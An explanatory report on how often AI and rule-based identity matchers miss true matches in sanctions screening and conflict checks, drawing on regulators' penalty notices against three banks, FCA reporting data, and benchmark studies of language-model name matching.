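# Estimating missed matches in AI identity matching for sanctions and conflict checks

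## What is identity matching in compliance, and why do its misses go unseen?

Identity matching is the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same person or organisation. Statisticians call it record linkage, and computer scientists often call it entity resolution or entity matching. The task is difficult because institutions don't all record the same identifying number, people have aliases and names in several alphabets, companies rename themselves, and clerks mistype dates of birth. Compliance departments, whose job is to keep a firm within the law, rely on identity matching particularly for sanctions and conflict checks.

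Sanctions screening compares customers and payment parties with official lists of people and organisations that firms may not deal with. The United Nations, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all issue such lists. A bank that finds a listed person among its customers must refuse the business or freeze the money. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes in its *Sanctions Screening Guidance* between customer screening, which a bank runs when an account opens and repeats at intervals, and transaction screening, which must happen before the money moves. Liability for breaches is strict, so a bank can break the law without knowing whom it served. A bank can largely choose how it searches. No law or rule explicitly requires automated screening, according to the *Guidance notes for completion of the Annual Financial Crime Report* (2022)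 from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK.

A conflict check is a law firm's search of its own records, before it accepts new work, for any current or former client whose interests would bar or restrict that work. If a prospective client wants to sue a haulage company, for example, the firm needs to know whether it ever advised that company, perhaps ten years ago and under another name. The firm's records are private, so an outsider has nothing public to compare the results with. Law firms also have sanctions duties, and the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, recommends the FCA's findings on banks to them in its notice *FCA report on sanctions systems and controls*.

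### One record through the system

A man whose given name appears on a sanctions list as Abd al-Rahman might open an account in Turkey, where the name is usually spelled Abdurrahman.

A bank first records a customer's name, date of birth and nationality, and later stages of screening can use only what it recorded. A clerk might swap the day and month of birth. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which draws on assessments of over 150 firms since February 2022, describes worse cases, in which the date of birth was missing, incomplete or a placeholder. The bank's copy of the sanctions list also has to be up to date. Around two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's proactive work said they loaded list updates within a day.

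Next comes the candidate search, a fast step that picks which pairs of records get a close comparison. It is needed because there are too many pairs to compare them all closely. Huyut (2026) compiled 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU lists in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, and a bank with a million customers would have about 7.1 billion pairs to check against them. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and other public records, reduces that number. Its software indexes short runs of letters from each name, along with identifiers such as passport and tax numbers, and pairs up records that share some of these. If two records share nothing in the index, they never get a close comparison.

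Huyut's candidate search scored each pair of names for similarity and kept those scoring 85 or more. It also ran a second search using embeddings, which turn names into lists of numbers so that software can measure how close they are. The candidate search handled typing errors well, but it did much less well with respellings like the one in this man's record. If the search drops him, no human or machine reviewer sees him. Huyut calls the losses at this stage "the largest misses in the system".

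If his record gets through the search, it goes with the list entry to the AI matcher, which scores or judges each pair. Huyut gave three large language models the customer's record, the full list entry and a 291-word bank policy. Each model had to classify the names as the same, variants or different, classify the dates as matching, slightly different or conflicting, and decide whether to escalate. Under that policy, a swapped day and month counts as a minor discrepancy and a transliteration counts as the same name, so the correct answer for this man is to escalate.

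Other matchers produce a score instead of a verdict, and the bank then sets a threshold, the score above which a pair becomes an alert. A lower threshold catches more odd spellings and sends more innocent customers to review. Scores can be badly wrong in either direction. Smith and colleagues show two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name, a country and a sanctions programme but have different national ID numbers and different fathers. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored them 0.98, close to the maximum, as the same person. (The order of the stages also varies. In Huyut's system a similarity threshold raised the alerts and the language models then decided which to clear.)

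Human review is the last stage. An analyst compares the customer with the list entry and either clears the alert or passes it to a more senior investigator. Analysts sometimes clear true matches, which the FCA lists among the causes of the breaches that firms report. These mistakes leave a case file that somebody can reopen. A pair that the matcher scored below the threshold may leave a number in a log, but if the candidate search never paired the customer with the right entry, there is no record of the pair.

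### Identity and ownership

Suppose the same man owns a grain-trading company, and the company opens an account. The company's record has a name, registration number and address that don't resemble anything in his list entry. An ideal matcher would reject the pair because a company and its owner are different entities. Huyut makes the same distinction for corporate families, where the linked records belong to different entities by design.

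Sanctions can also apply to a company that is not on the list if a listed person owns or controls it. To find such a company, a bank needs ownership information from a company register or the customer's own declaration. It can then match the owner's name against the list in the ordinary way. Some firms and vendors also add these companies to internal lists, so that the company's own name produces a match. The FCA found that firms struggled most when ownership ran through several layers or through intermediaries. Law firms have the same difficulty when an opposing party is a client's subsidiary that trades under an unrelated name.

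A system could therefore match every identity correctly while the bank kept doing business with thirty companies owned by listed people. The error rates below cover only identity matching.

### The example bank and its error rates

In this report, a true match is a pair of records that refer to the same person or organisation, whether or not the system flags them. A missed match, or false negative, is a true match that the system does not flag or that a reviewer wrongly clears. Compliance documents often define a true match by what the system found. The Wolfsberg Group's glossary, for example, defines it as a kind of screening result. Under that definition, a listed customer who raised no alert is not a true match, so the system cannot have missed one.

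As an example, an invented bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are on a sanctions list. Its system flags 5,000 customers, and 80 of those are true matches. The AI matcher scores and rejects another 10,000, 15 of them wrongly. The candidate search never passes the remaining 985,000 to the matcher, and 5 of them are on the list. For simplicity, the human reviewers in this example make no mistakes.

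| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true matches found | 4,920 false alarms | 5,000 |
| Cleared | 20 missed matches | 994,980 rightly cleared | 995,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, and each answers a different question.

| Rate | Definition | Example bank | Visible to the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | True matches found, divided by all alerts | 80 / 5,000 = 1.6% | Yes |
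| Recall | True matches found, divided by all true matches | 80 / 100 = 80% | No |
| False-negative rate | Missed matches, divided by all true matches | 20 / 100 = 20% | No |
| False omission rate | Missed matches, divided by all cleared records | 20 / 995,000 = about 0.002% | No |

The false-negative rate and the false omission rate count the same 20 missed people, but the first is one in five listed customers and the second is about one in 50,000 cleared customers. Someone trying to reassure a regulator would therefore quote the second. Plain accuracy, the share of all customers the system sorted correctly, is an even worse guide. The example bank scores 99.5%, while a system that never flagged anyone would score 99.99%.

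The 20% miss rate is for the whole system. The candidate search missed 5 of the 100 listed customers, and the AI matcher missed 15 of the 95 that reached it, or 15.8%. A vendor who tested only the matcher, on pairs assembled in advance, would report 15.8% and would not detect the five customers the search missed.

The miss rate also depends on what the bank counts. Many people appear on more than one list: Huyut's 7,103 entries came down to 5,296 persons after linking the UK and EU records. If a system matches a customer to the UK entry but overlooks the EU one, it has missed one of two matching pairs but no customers. Counting payments can instead raise the rate. Suppose each of the example bank's 80 detected customers attempts one payment before the bank freezes the account, while the 20 undetected ones each make 40 payments over the year, and payment screening misses them because of the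 same spelling. The bank then misses 800 of 880 payments, or 91%, although it missed only 20% of the customers. Similarly, if a law firm overlooks one former client filed under an old company name and takes on three legal matters against that company, it has missed one client but three conflicts. Two firms can compare their rates only if they count the same thing.

### Why alerts cannot give the rate

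If reviewers confirm T true matches and the system misses M others, the false-negative rate is M / (T + M). The example bank's alert file records 5,000 alerts and 80 confirmed matches, so T is 80, but it contains no information about M. The file would be the same for any M from 0 to 995,000, the number of cleared customers.

So a second bank could have the same 5,000 alerts and 80 confirmed matches but only 82 listed customers in all, which gives a false-negative rate of 2.4%. A third bank with the same alerts and confirmed matches but 400 listed customers would have a rate of 80%. An auditor who read every alert and checked every reviewer's decision at all three banks would find no difference between them.

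Alert statistics can improve while detection gets worse. If the example bank installs a stricter matcher, it might get 1,000 alerts the following year, with 70 true matches among them. Precision rises from 1.6% to 7%, and the reviewers' workload falls by four-fifths. The drop from 80 true matches to 70 could mean that the new matcher missed ten more listed customers, or that fewer listed people applied for accounts.

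Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. For instance, men with a high reading on the PSA blood test get a prostate biopsy, but men with a low reading mostly do not, so nobody learns how many of the second group have cancer. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. An imaging test is abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 turn out to have the disease.

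Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (the medical word for recall) of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to full size gives about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so the scan caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

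The correction works only because some patients with normal scans had biopsies. It also assumes that those 40 were typical of the other 360, which would be false if doctors had picked them for worrying symptoms. The result depends heavily on a few patients. If 2 of the 40 had been diseased instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with 1 it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds so few false negatives.

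A bank that reviews only its alerts has less to work with than the imaging study, because it has checked all 5,000 flagged customers and none of the 995,000 cleared ones. Recall among the checked records is 80 out of 80, but any system would get a perfect score this way, because the checked records include no missed matches. The bank can't use the corrected formula either. The formula requires the share of missed matches among the cleared records that the bank has checked, and with none checked, that share is zero divided by zero.

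### What a count of zero means

Many UK financial firms file an annual financial crime return called REP-CRIM, and this problem affects figures the FCA published about them in May 2026. In 2024–25, 70% of the firms that filed the return used automated screening and 81% screened their customers repeatedly. The FCA says that "of these", 95% had found no true sanctions match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none in the payments they screened.

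The FCA does not say whether "these" are the firms with automated screening, repeat screening, or both. The wording places them among the firms that file the return, so they are a different group from the about 150 firms whose controls the FCA assessed in person. The 95% figure does not mean that 95% of UK banks have found nothing.

The return counts only matches that the firm detected. The form, reproduced in the FCA's *Annual Financial Crime Reporting Requirements for Cryptoasset Businesses* (2021), has one box for true customer matches and another for true payment matches. The FCA's guidance defines these as matches that the firm reported to the authorities, and a firm that detected none enters 0. The form has no box for missed matches, and a firm would not know how many to enter.

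Many of the zeros are probably genuine. The FCA's *Extension of Annual Financial Crime Reporting Obligation* (2021) raised the number of firms that must file the return from about 2,500 to about 7,000, starting in March 2022. Many of the new firms were included regardless of revenue, among them electronic money institutions and certain firms that manage investments. A small investment manager with a few hundred domestic clients may well have no listed customers.

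At that size, a single result of zero matches barely helps distinguish a perfect screen from a flawed one, or even from one that detects nothing. A firm with 2,000 customers and the example bank's proportion of listed people, one in 10,000, should expect roughly 0.2 listed customers. If listed people turn up independently of one another, the chance that the firm has none is about 82%, so a perfect screen would report zero 82% of the time. A screen with the example bank's 20% false-negative rate would report zero 85% of the time, and a screen that detected nothing would always report zero.

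Collecting reports of zero matches from thousands of firms does not show how many matches their screens missed. The share of firms reporting zero depends on the expected number of listed customers per firm multiplied by recall, the fraction of those customers the screen catches, and many combinations give the same product. If all firms were alike, about 95% would report zero if they averaged 0.05 listed customers each and had perfect screens, or if they averaged 0.2 and their screens caught only about one in four. Real firms differ widely in size and clientele, which adds more unknowns.

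A zero would be much harder to explain by luck at a large bank with many international customers. If one in 10,000 customers were listed, a bank with a million customers would expect to have 100 listed customers. Screening does fail at large banks. The FCA fined Starling Bank, which had 3.6 million customers by 2023, £29 million after the bank discovered that its automated system had for years screened customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. The May 2026 report doesn't break down the 95% by firm size, so readers cannot tell how many of the zeros come from large banks of this kind.

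## How have missed sanctions matches come to light?

Most of what outsiders know about missed matches comes from regulators, who publish an account of what went wrong when they penalise a bank. Three recent cases have enough detail to show where each match was missed and who noticed. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK's finance ministry that enforces financial sanctions, penalised Bank of Scotland in November 2025 and Citibank's London branch in August 2026. Its American counterpart, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), settled with Bank of America in October 2026.

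### Bank of Scotland

On 6 February 2023, a British citizen whom the UK had added to its sanctions list in December 2020 used a UK passport to open a current account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* on Bank of Scotland, the forename in the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter compared with the sanctions list, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one changed letter. The changed letters are common equivalents when Russian names are transliterated into English.

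An invented pair with the same differences is "Dmitry Nikolayevich Bolkonsky" on the list and "Dmitrii Bolkonski" in the passport. Simple matching software counts the single-character edits that turn one name into the other. Here it needs 13 edits, and the longer name has 29 characters including spaces, so the similarity is 55%. Without the middle name, it needs 3 edits in 17 characters, and the similarity is 82%. A bank that looked only at pairs scoring 85% or more would discard this pair either way. A rule that treated "y", "i" and "ii" as the same ending would make the forenames and surnames identical.

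Bank of Scotland's system raised no sanctions alert when the account opened or in the 18 days that followed. OFSI found that the software could not account for the changed letters, and that the bank had not added alternative spellings to its list, either from a commercial supplier or from its own information. Fixing either problem might have triggered an alert. OFSI does not say whether the system never compared the two names or compared them and gave them a low score.

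The passport spelling did appear in a commercial list that the bank used to screen for politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions and those close to them, whose accounts need extra checks. This screening, in effect a second search for the same person, produced an alert on 7 February. On 20 February a reviewer checked news coverage and found that the customer was under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed the person from their lists, when only the EU had. The bank had not explicitly told staff to pass every possible sanctions link to its specialists, so the case stopped there until 24 February, when staff investigating a related account identified the customer.

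By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, including £75,000 that arrived between 20 and 24 February. The customer got through screening because of the spelling, but nearly all the money moved after the review had started. The four incoming payments came from another account at Bank of Scotland, so no other bank could screen them.

### Citibank's London branch

OFSI's penalty of £4.7 million on Citibank covered 970 payments worth £19.7 million, most of them made from February to November 2022, when the UK was rapidly adding Russian people and companies to its sanctions list. The largest group involved Sovcomflot, a Russian shipping company. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* on Citibank, the UK list named the company as "Sovcomflot", while Citibank's customer files had "PAO Sovcomflot". PAO is a Russian abbreviation for a type of company, like "plc". The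 screening software did not allow for the prefix, so it raised no alert.

Sovcomflot's name appeared in Citibank's files because it owned or controlled 29 entities that held 32 accounts there, though it was not a customer itself. The bank had recorded the ownership link, which is often the hard part, but failed to match two nearly identical names. Citibank processed 328 transactions worth about £5.4 million for these entities, partly because its manual procedures for restricting accounts were slow.

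Citibank learned of these breaches only because a letter from OFSI prompted it to review its accounts. In 2022 the bank mistakenly told OFSI that PAO Sovcomflot was its customer, and OFSI did not get the full explanation of the screening failure until August 2025, three years after the payments.

Other payments got through because Citibank's payment software added correspondent banks after screening each payment and did not screen again. Correspondent banks handle money on behalf of other banks, and international payments often pass through them. In 19 cases, the software added a Russian bank that was on the UK list. Another 14 payments, worth about £4 million, passed between companies that a listed Russian owned or controlled. The software added Citibank's London branch to these payments after screening, and staff did not notice that the payments now had a UK connection.

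A further 165 payments identified the listed bank only by a code, which is normal in payment messages. Citibank had not yet added those codes to its own list entries. Staff added them on 5 April 2022 but left out one bank, and five of the 165 payments went to that bank over the following weeks. In six more cases, another bank asked Citibank to send a payment back. The return message named only the next bank in the chain, not the listed Russian bank at the end. Citibank had that name in the original payment message but did not use it.

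People also made mistakes after the software had flagged possible matches. Alerts about one listed Russian's companies waited in a backlog for weeks, and staff wrongly decided that this person owned too little of one company for the sanctions to apply. Alert handlers also made wrong decisions on nine unconnected payments between March 2022 and February 2025, in one case because a handler mistook the sender for the recipient. Not all of the 970 payments were missed matches. In 177 of them, Citibank deducted its own fees or taxes from an account, mostly after it had identified a possible match and restricted the account.

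### Bank of America

Bank of America paid OFAC $11.7 million to settle 475 apparent sanctions violations, worth $14.8 million, between September 2021 and April 2025. Another part of the US Treasury imposed a $1.2 billion penalty for money-laundering failures at the same time, as reported in *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a specialist's summary, traces the apparent sanctions violations to four problems, none of which was a difference in spelling.

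The main problem, which accounted for 403 of the violations, again involved correspondent banks. Bank of America chose them from a vendor's directory that still included banks the US had sanctioned. Unlike Citibank, it screened each payment after choosing the route, but many still got through. Some went out before the bank had updated its screening filter, analysts mistakenly cleared others, and a suppression rule released the rest. This rule hid any new alert that exactly matched one an analyst had already cleared as false. Mondaq's *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet on Sanctions Due Diligence* notes that OFAC has issued guidance on such "false hit lists". They save reviewers from clearing the same innocent namesake repeatedly, but if an analyst clears a true match by mistake, the system also hides every identical alert that follows.

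The bank had known since March 2022 that the directory included listed banks. It ran one narrow look-back (a re-examination of past payments) but did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC subpoenaed it in January 2025.

The bank's customer screening had a different flaw. It gave alerts low or medium priority even when the customer's name and date of birth exactly matched the list. Three listed people made 31 transactions, worth $56,258, between September 2021 and February 2024. These cases fit awkwardly into the definition of a missed match, because the system flagged the customers and no reviewer cleared them, but the alerts sat unread. If an overseer counted misses in 2025, after reviewers had caught up, all three would appear as successes. A useful error rate therefore needs a deadline after which an unread alert counts as a miss.

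The bank also screened against out-of-date lists. For five weeks in 2023, a vendor's mistake kept changes to the US list out of the bank's file, and the bank processed six transactions for listed organisations. It noticed in July, about a month after another American bank had blocked one of those payments. In February 2025 its own systems failed to load the previous day's additions to the list. It processed 26 transactions that day for a newly listed ship management company, then reviewed its past transactions and reported itself.

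The remaining violations came from mishandled business accounts. In May 2023 an analyst dismissed an alert about a newly listed person, although it showed that the person owned a business with an account at the bank. The bank rescreened the account in September, but this produced more alerts than staff could handle, and nobody recognised the problem until about July 2024. In those 14 months the business made six transactions totalling $340.

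### Where the matches got lost

The table sorts the failures by stage and adds several unnamed firms from the FCA's May 2026 review. "Coverage" means that all or part of a record or payment was never screened.

| Stage | What went wrong | What exposed it | Could better name matching have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Bank of America's list lacked recent additions | The 2025 case: the bank's own look-back | No |
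| List | Citibank's list entries lacked bank codes | Citibank reported it | No |
| Customer or payment data | Citibank's return messages omitted the final bank | Citibank reported it | No |
| Coverage | Citibank added correspondent banks after screening | Citibank reported it | No |
| Coverage | A broken data feed at a wholesale bank left transactions unscreened | A later internal review | No |
| Candidate search or scoring | Bank of Scotland's system did not match the passport spelling | Investigation of a related account | Yes |
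| Candidate search or scoring | Citibank's system did not match "PAO Sovcomflot" | A letter from OFSI | Yes |
| Candidate search or scoring | A retail bank's phonetic and spelling rules were inadequate | The FCA does not say | Yes |
| Candidate search or scoring | A wholesale bank's filter needed ship names in a set format | The FCA does not say | Partly: the bank also had to add the ships to its list |
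| Human review | Bank of Scotland's reviewer misread the customer's status | Investigation of a related account | No |
| Human review | Bank of America's analysts wrongly cleared alerts, and a rule repeated some decisions | Full extent: an OFAC subpoena | No |

In the three penalty cases, failures of name matching affected 352 of 1,469 payments and other transactions, or 24%: all 24 at Bank of Scotland, 328 of Citibank's 970 and none of Bank of America's 475. A simple list of company prefixes would have dealt with PAO, and a table of Russian spelling equivalents would have dealt with most of the passport problem. A large language model would probably recognise both pairs of names as matches, but only if the candidate search passed them to it.

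That 24% may well understate how much name matching matters, because the other failures are easier to find afterwards. When a list fails to load, the bank can identify the affected days, load the correct list and run the same payments through the same software. The missing alerts then appear, as they did at Bank of America in February 2025. But if the software cannot match a spelling, running it again won't reveal the missed match. Bank of Scotland would have got the same result however many times it screened its new customer with the same list and settings.

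### Who gets found

Each of these missed matches came to light through something other than the original sanctions screen. At Bank of Scotland, it was a related account. One group of Citibank payments in 2025 came up through a money-laundering alert on a company whose owner was on the sanctions list, although staff first sent the case to the wrong team, which closed it. In the FCA's review, an alert from a monitoring system led a retail bank to discover that it had returned money to a newly listed customer.

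Regulators find some cases themselves or hear of them from others. The law firm Freshfields, summarising OFSI's annual review, reports 394 new suspected breaches of financial sanctions in 2024–25, 180 of which were not reported by the firms involved. OFSI had 240 active cases in April 2025, 151 of them from sources other than self-reports, up from 108. Trade sanctions, which restrict goods and services, have their own UK enforcement office. *Trade Sanctions Developments*, a summary by the law firm RPC, reports that the office's intelligence staff started only 6% of its new cases and the rest came from reports. These figures cover every kind of breach, including licence violations and mistakes with frozen accounts, so the share that began as a missed match is unknown.

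Some customers are very unlikely to be found in any of these ways. The listed man whose bank spells his name Abdurrahman might hold no public office, so no list of politicians would include him. He might have no relatives at the bank, and his salary and rent might look like anyone else's. If his landlord banks at the same branch, no other bank would screen his rent payments. OFSI had an obvious reason to ask a bank with many Russian clients about a shipping company as prominent as Sovcomflot, but it would have no particular reason to ask about him.

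Discovered misses are therefore a biased sample. Suppose that, at the example bank, checks on politicians and investigations of related accounts expose 6 of the 15 listed customers whom the AI matcher rejected and none of the 5 whom the candidate search dropped. With 6 known misses and 80 true matches found, the bank might calculate a false-negative rate of 6/86, or 7%, when the real rate is 20%. It would also conclude that its candidate search misses no one. A second bank with identical screening but more diligent investigators might expose 12 of the 15. Its apparent rate would be 12/92, or 13%, almost twice the first bank's, because its investigators found more of the misses.

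Repairs can skew the sample further, because they can turn up many more cases of a fault the bank already knows about and none of faults nobody has noticed. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014) reports an earlier Bank of America settlement, for $16.6 million. In the settlement agreement, OFAC noted that the bank had disclosed most of the apparent violations as a result of work to correct the screening deficiency that caused them.

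Penalty discounts encourage firms to report the breaches they find, but give them less reason to look for more. OFSI halved Bank of Scotland's penalty because the bank reported promptly. A firm that never searches its cleared records has nothing to report, and if no other control exposes the misses, it pays no penalty.

Even a complete list of misses would not give a miss rate without the number of true matches the bank caught, which the accounts of the three penalty cases leave out. Citibank let through 970 payments that it should have stopped. Its miss rate would be 50% if it correctly stopped another 970 over the same period, but 1% if it correctly stopped 96,030. OFSI needed only the payments that got through to decide whether Citibank broke the law and how seriously.

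### How long misses stay hidden

Of the breaches that firms reported to the FCA in 2025, 35% related to activity from earlier years, down from 48% in 2024. Firms took an average of 116 days to report a potential breach after identifying it, down from 120 days in 2024. The most common cause was a weakness in screening or in handling alerts, though the FCA does not give shares for each cause or separate missed matches from other breaches.

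Reporting delay alone could account for most of the 35% figure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that many breaches stay hidden for a long time. If breaches happened at a steady rate, and firms noticed each one immediately and reported it 116 days later, the breaches reported in 2025 would have happened between early September 2024 and early September 2025, and 116/365, or 32%, would date from 2024. The same calculation for 2024 gives 33%, compared with the actual 48%. The extra 15 points could come from breaches that firms were slow to notice, or from the larger number of breaches in the first years of the Russia sanctions.

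The drop from 48% to 35% is also hard to interpret. Firms may be noticing breaches sooner, or they may be searching their old records less. The figures leave out breaches not yet found. If a bank discovers in 2028 that it has been serving a listed customer since 2025, that breach will count towards the 2028 figure, not the 2025 one.

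## How often do AI matchers miss a known match in benchmark tests?

Researchers can measure a miss rate with a benchmark, but not from penalty notices. They run a matcher on pairs of records whose correct answers they already know and count the true matches it rejects. Published miss rates for language models range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the names and the instructions. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, missed 0.9% of the true matches when Smith and colleagues tested it on sanctions data. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) reports that GPT-4o missed 7.9% on Indian names.

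### How software scores two names

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into another. A similarity score based on it rates "Dmitry Nikolayevich Bolkonsky" and "Dmitrii Bolkonski" as 55% similar. "PAO Sovcomflot" becomes "Sovcomflot" after 4 deletions in 14 characters, so the two are 71% similar, and a bank with a threshold of 85% would get no alert.

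Jaro-Winkler similarity uses the letters that two names share in roughly the same positions. If m letters match, and t is half the number of those in a different order, the basic score is the average of m over the length of the first name, m over the length of the second, and (m − t)/m. "Robert" and "Roberta" share six letters in the same order, which gives (6/6 + 6/7 + 6/6)/3, or 0.95, and a bonus for identical opening letters raises this to 0.97. "Robert" and "Bob" share two letters in the opposite order, which gives (2/6 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3, or 0.50. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses these names to show a weakness of the method, which scores two names that probably belong to different people much higher than a name and its nickname.

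Token methods split names into words. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so writing the surname first doesn't lower the score. Token set puts aside the words that both names share and gives 100 if either name then has no words left, so it would match "PAO Sovcomflot" perfectly. It still depends on spelling. Suppose the listed man is Abd al-Rahman Haddad (an invented surname) and his account says Abdurrahman Haddad. A common version of token set, the one in Huyut's candidate search, scores the pair 84 if the bank's software replaces the hyphen with a space and 86 if it deletes the hyphen. With a threshold of 85, he would be flagged for review only if the software deletes the hyphen.

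A language model follows written instructions instead of a formula. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) told each model that it was an expert in judging whether two names match, showed it three matching and three non-matching pairs, and required it to score a new pair with one whole number from 0 to 100. A bank can apply a threshold to that score, although a score of 90 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of a match. Other prompts require a verdict instead of a score. For example, Smith and colleagues told models to look for contradictions between two records and to call them a match if there were none.

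Language models are slow, so a bank may want to use them only for doubtful pairs. In Allen and Hatfield's cascade, identical strings score 100. For other pairs, the software calculates a weighted ratio, the best of several edit-distance and token scores after small penalties. Pairs below 45 get 0, pairs above 98 get 100, and the software sends only the rest to the language model.

The lower bound can also exclude a true match. One of Dasanaike's test pairs joins "Мириманов, Виль Борисович" to "Vil Mirimanov". The two strings have no letters in common, so without transliteration the ratio would be close to 0 and the pair would never reach the model. *How LLMs are changing screening* (OpenSanctions, 2026) describes a different cascade, which OpenSanctions uses to merge entries from different lists. Two language models judge each pair that name matching proposes, one as an analyst and the other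 as a sceptical senior reviewer. If they disagree, a person decides.

### The Federal Reserve staff study

Allen and Hatfield, of the Federal Reserve Board, took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists of March 2025. They compared each of these 689 strings with four others: an identical copy, a rewritten version with the same meaning, a lookalike with a different meaning, and an unrelated string. For "Havin Bank Limited", the rewritten version was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the lookalike was "Haven Banking Co." GPT-4o wrote the rewritten versions and lookalikes in batches of about 25, and Allen and Hatfield checked them. Each model therefore scored 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches.

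The tests covered a larger and a smaller model from each of four developers: Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Mistral Large and Mistral Small from Mistral AI, and Nova Pro and Nova Micro from Amazon. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The comparison methods were Levenshtein, Jaro-Winkler, token sort, token set and the weighted ratio, with thresholds from 80 to 95.

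On the raw text, the language models found 40% more true matches than the average of the four simple methods. Removing punctuation and standardising abbreviations, with 17 replacements for names (such as "limited" for "ltd") and 37 for addresses, cut that gain to about 17%. On the same cleaned text, the gain over the weighted ratio, the best of the spelling methods, was 11%. In that comparison, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms and the smaller ones 80% fewer. So more than half of the original gain came from variations that a short replacement table or a better formula could also handle.

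These are relative gains, and Allen and Hatfield show the underlying detection rates only as bars on a chart, but the test's design limits what those rates can be. Of the 1,378 true matches, 689 were identical copies, which every spelling method scores 100, so a spelling method finds at least 50% of the true matches. No model can find more than 1,378, so if the models found 11% more than the weighted ratio, the weighted ratio found at most about 1,241, or 90%. It therefore missed at least 137, all among the 689 rewritten strings, which were the only true matches that were hard to recognise. That is a miss rate of at least about 20% on those strings.

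By the same reasoning, the language models' recall was at least 70%, because they found 40% more true matches than methods that found at least half of them. Their recall was probably much higher, because the area under their precision-recall curves was about 99%, which requires finding nearly all the true matches with few false alarms.

If the weighted ratio had wrongly matched all 689 lookalikes and none of the unrelated strings, a 92% cut in false alarms would have left the larger models with about 55. The example bank should not expect the same cut, which would shrink its 4,920 false alarms to 394. The test's false alarms came from strings that differed in spelling or in a house number. Many of a bank's false alarms concern people with the same name as a listed person, and a model that sees only the names can't tell them apart.

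The language models' scores clustered between 0 and 10 for lookalikes and between 90 and 100 for true matches, so moving the threshold from 80 to 95 hardly changed their results. This makes the threshold easy to choose, but lowering it does little to recover missed matches. A bank can find a true match that a spelling method scores at 78 by lowering the threshold from 80 to 75, but no practical threshold will recover one that a language model scores at 5.

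Speed was the main drawback. Larger models took an average of 0.45 seconds per pair and smaller ones 0.34, while the spelling methods took about 7 milliseconds for 400 pairs. The cascade cut the larger models' time to 0.25 seconds per pair, or 0.12 for the fastest one, with almost the same accuracy. At 0.45 seconds per pair, the example bank's 15,000 scored customers would take just under two hours if each appears in only one pair. At that speed, comparing a million customers with all 7,103 list entries in Huyut's study one pair at a time would take about a century.

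### What the study supports

The result holds for company names and street addresses in a few European languages. Allen and Hatfield chose ten countries whose data they felt able to check: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They left out personal names because the US lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them. They note that the most common original languages on those lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Addresses made up 62% of the test, and nothing in it resembles names such as Dmitrii Bolkonski or Abdurrahman Haddad.

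Most of the rewritten strings abbreviated the original or changed its punctuation or word order. GPT-4o proposed them as plausible variations, and other language models may well recognise variations that a language model generated. GPT-4o was excluded from the tested models for this reason, though different models can miss the same variations. Real records contain worse errors, such as a missing surname or a name typed into the address field.

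Allen and Hatfield also gave each model the pairs to compare. They say they did not try to reproduce a full screening system, so the study measures the matcher but not the candidate search.

### Names from other alphabets

Huyut's test included the candidate search. It used 1,200 synthetic customers, each based on a real person on the UK or EU list, with 200 for each way of writing the name. The table gives the share of customers for whom the search raised an alert on the right entry.

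| How the bank wrote the name | Spelling search | Spelling search plus embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 100% | 100% |
| As a listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Words reordered or dropped | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |
| All six | 93.1% | 94.9% |

Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, whose list entries often include the original script. The 93.1% average reflects the equal mix of name types that Huyut chose. If a bank had 100 listed customers, 60 with Turkish spellings of Arabic names and 40 with exact names, the same spelling search would find about 81 of them.

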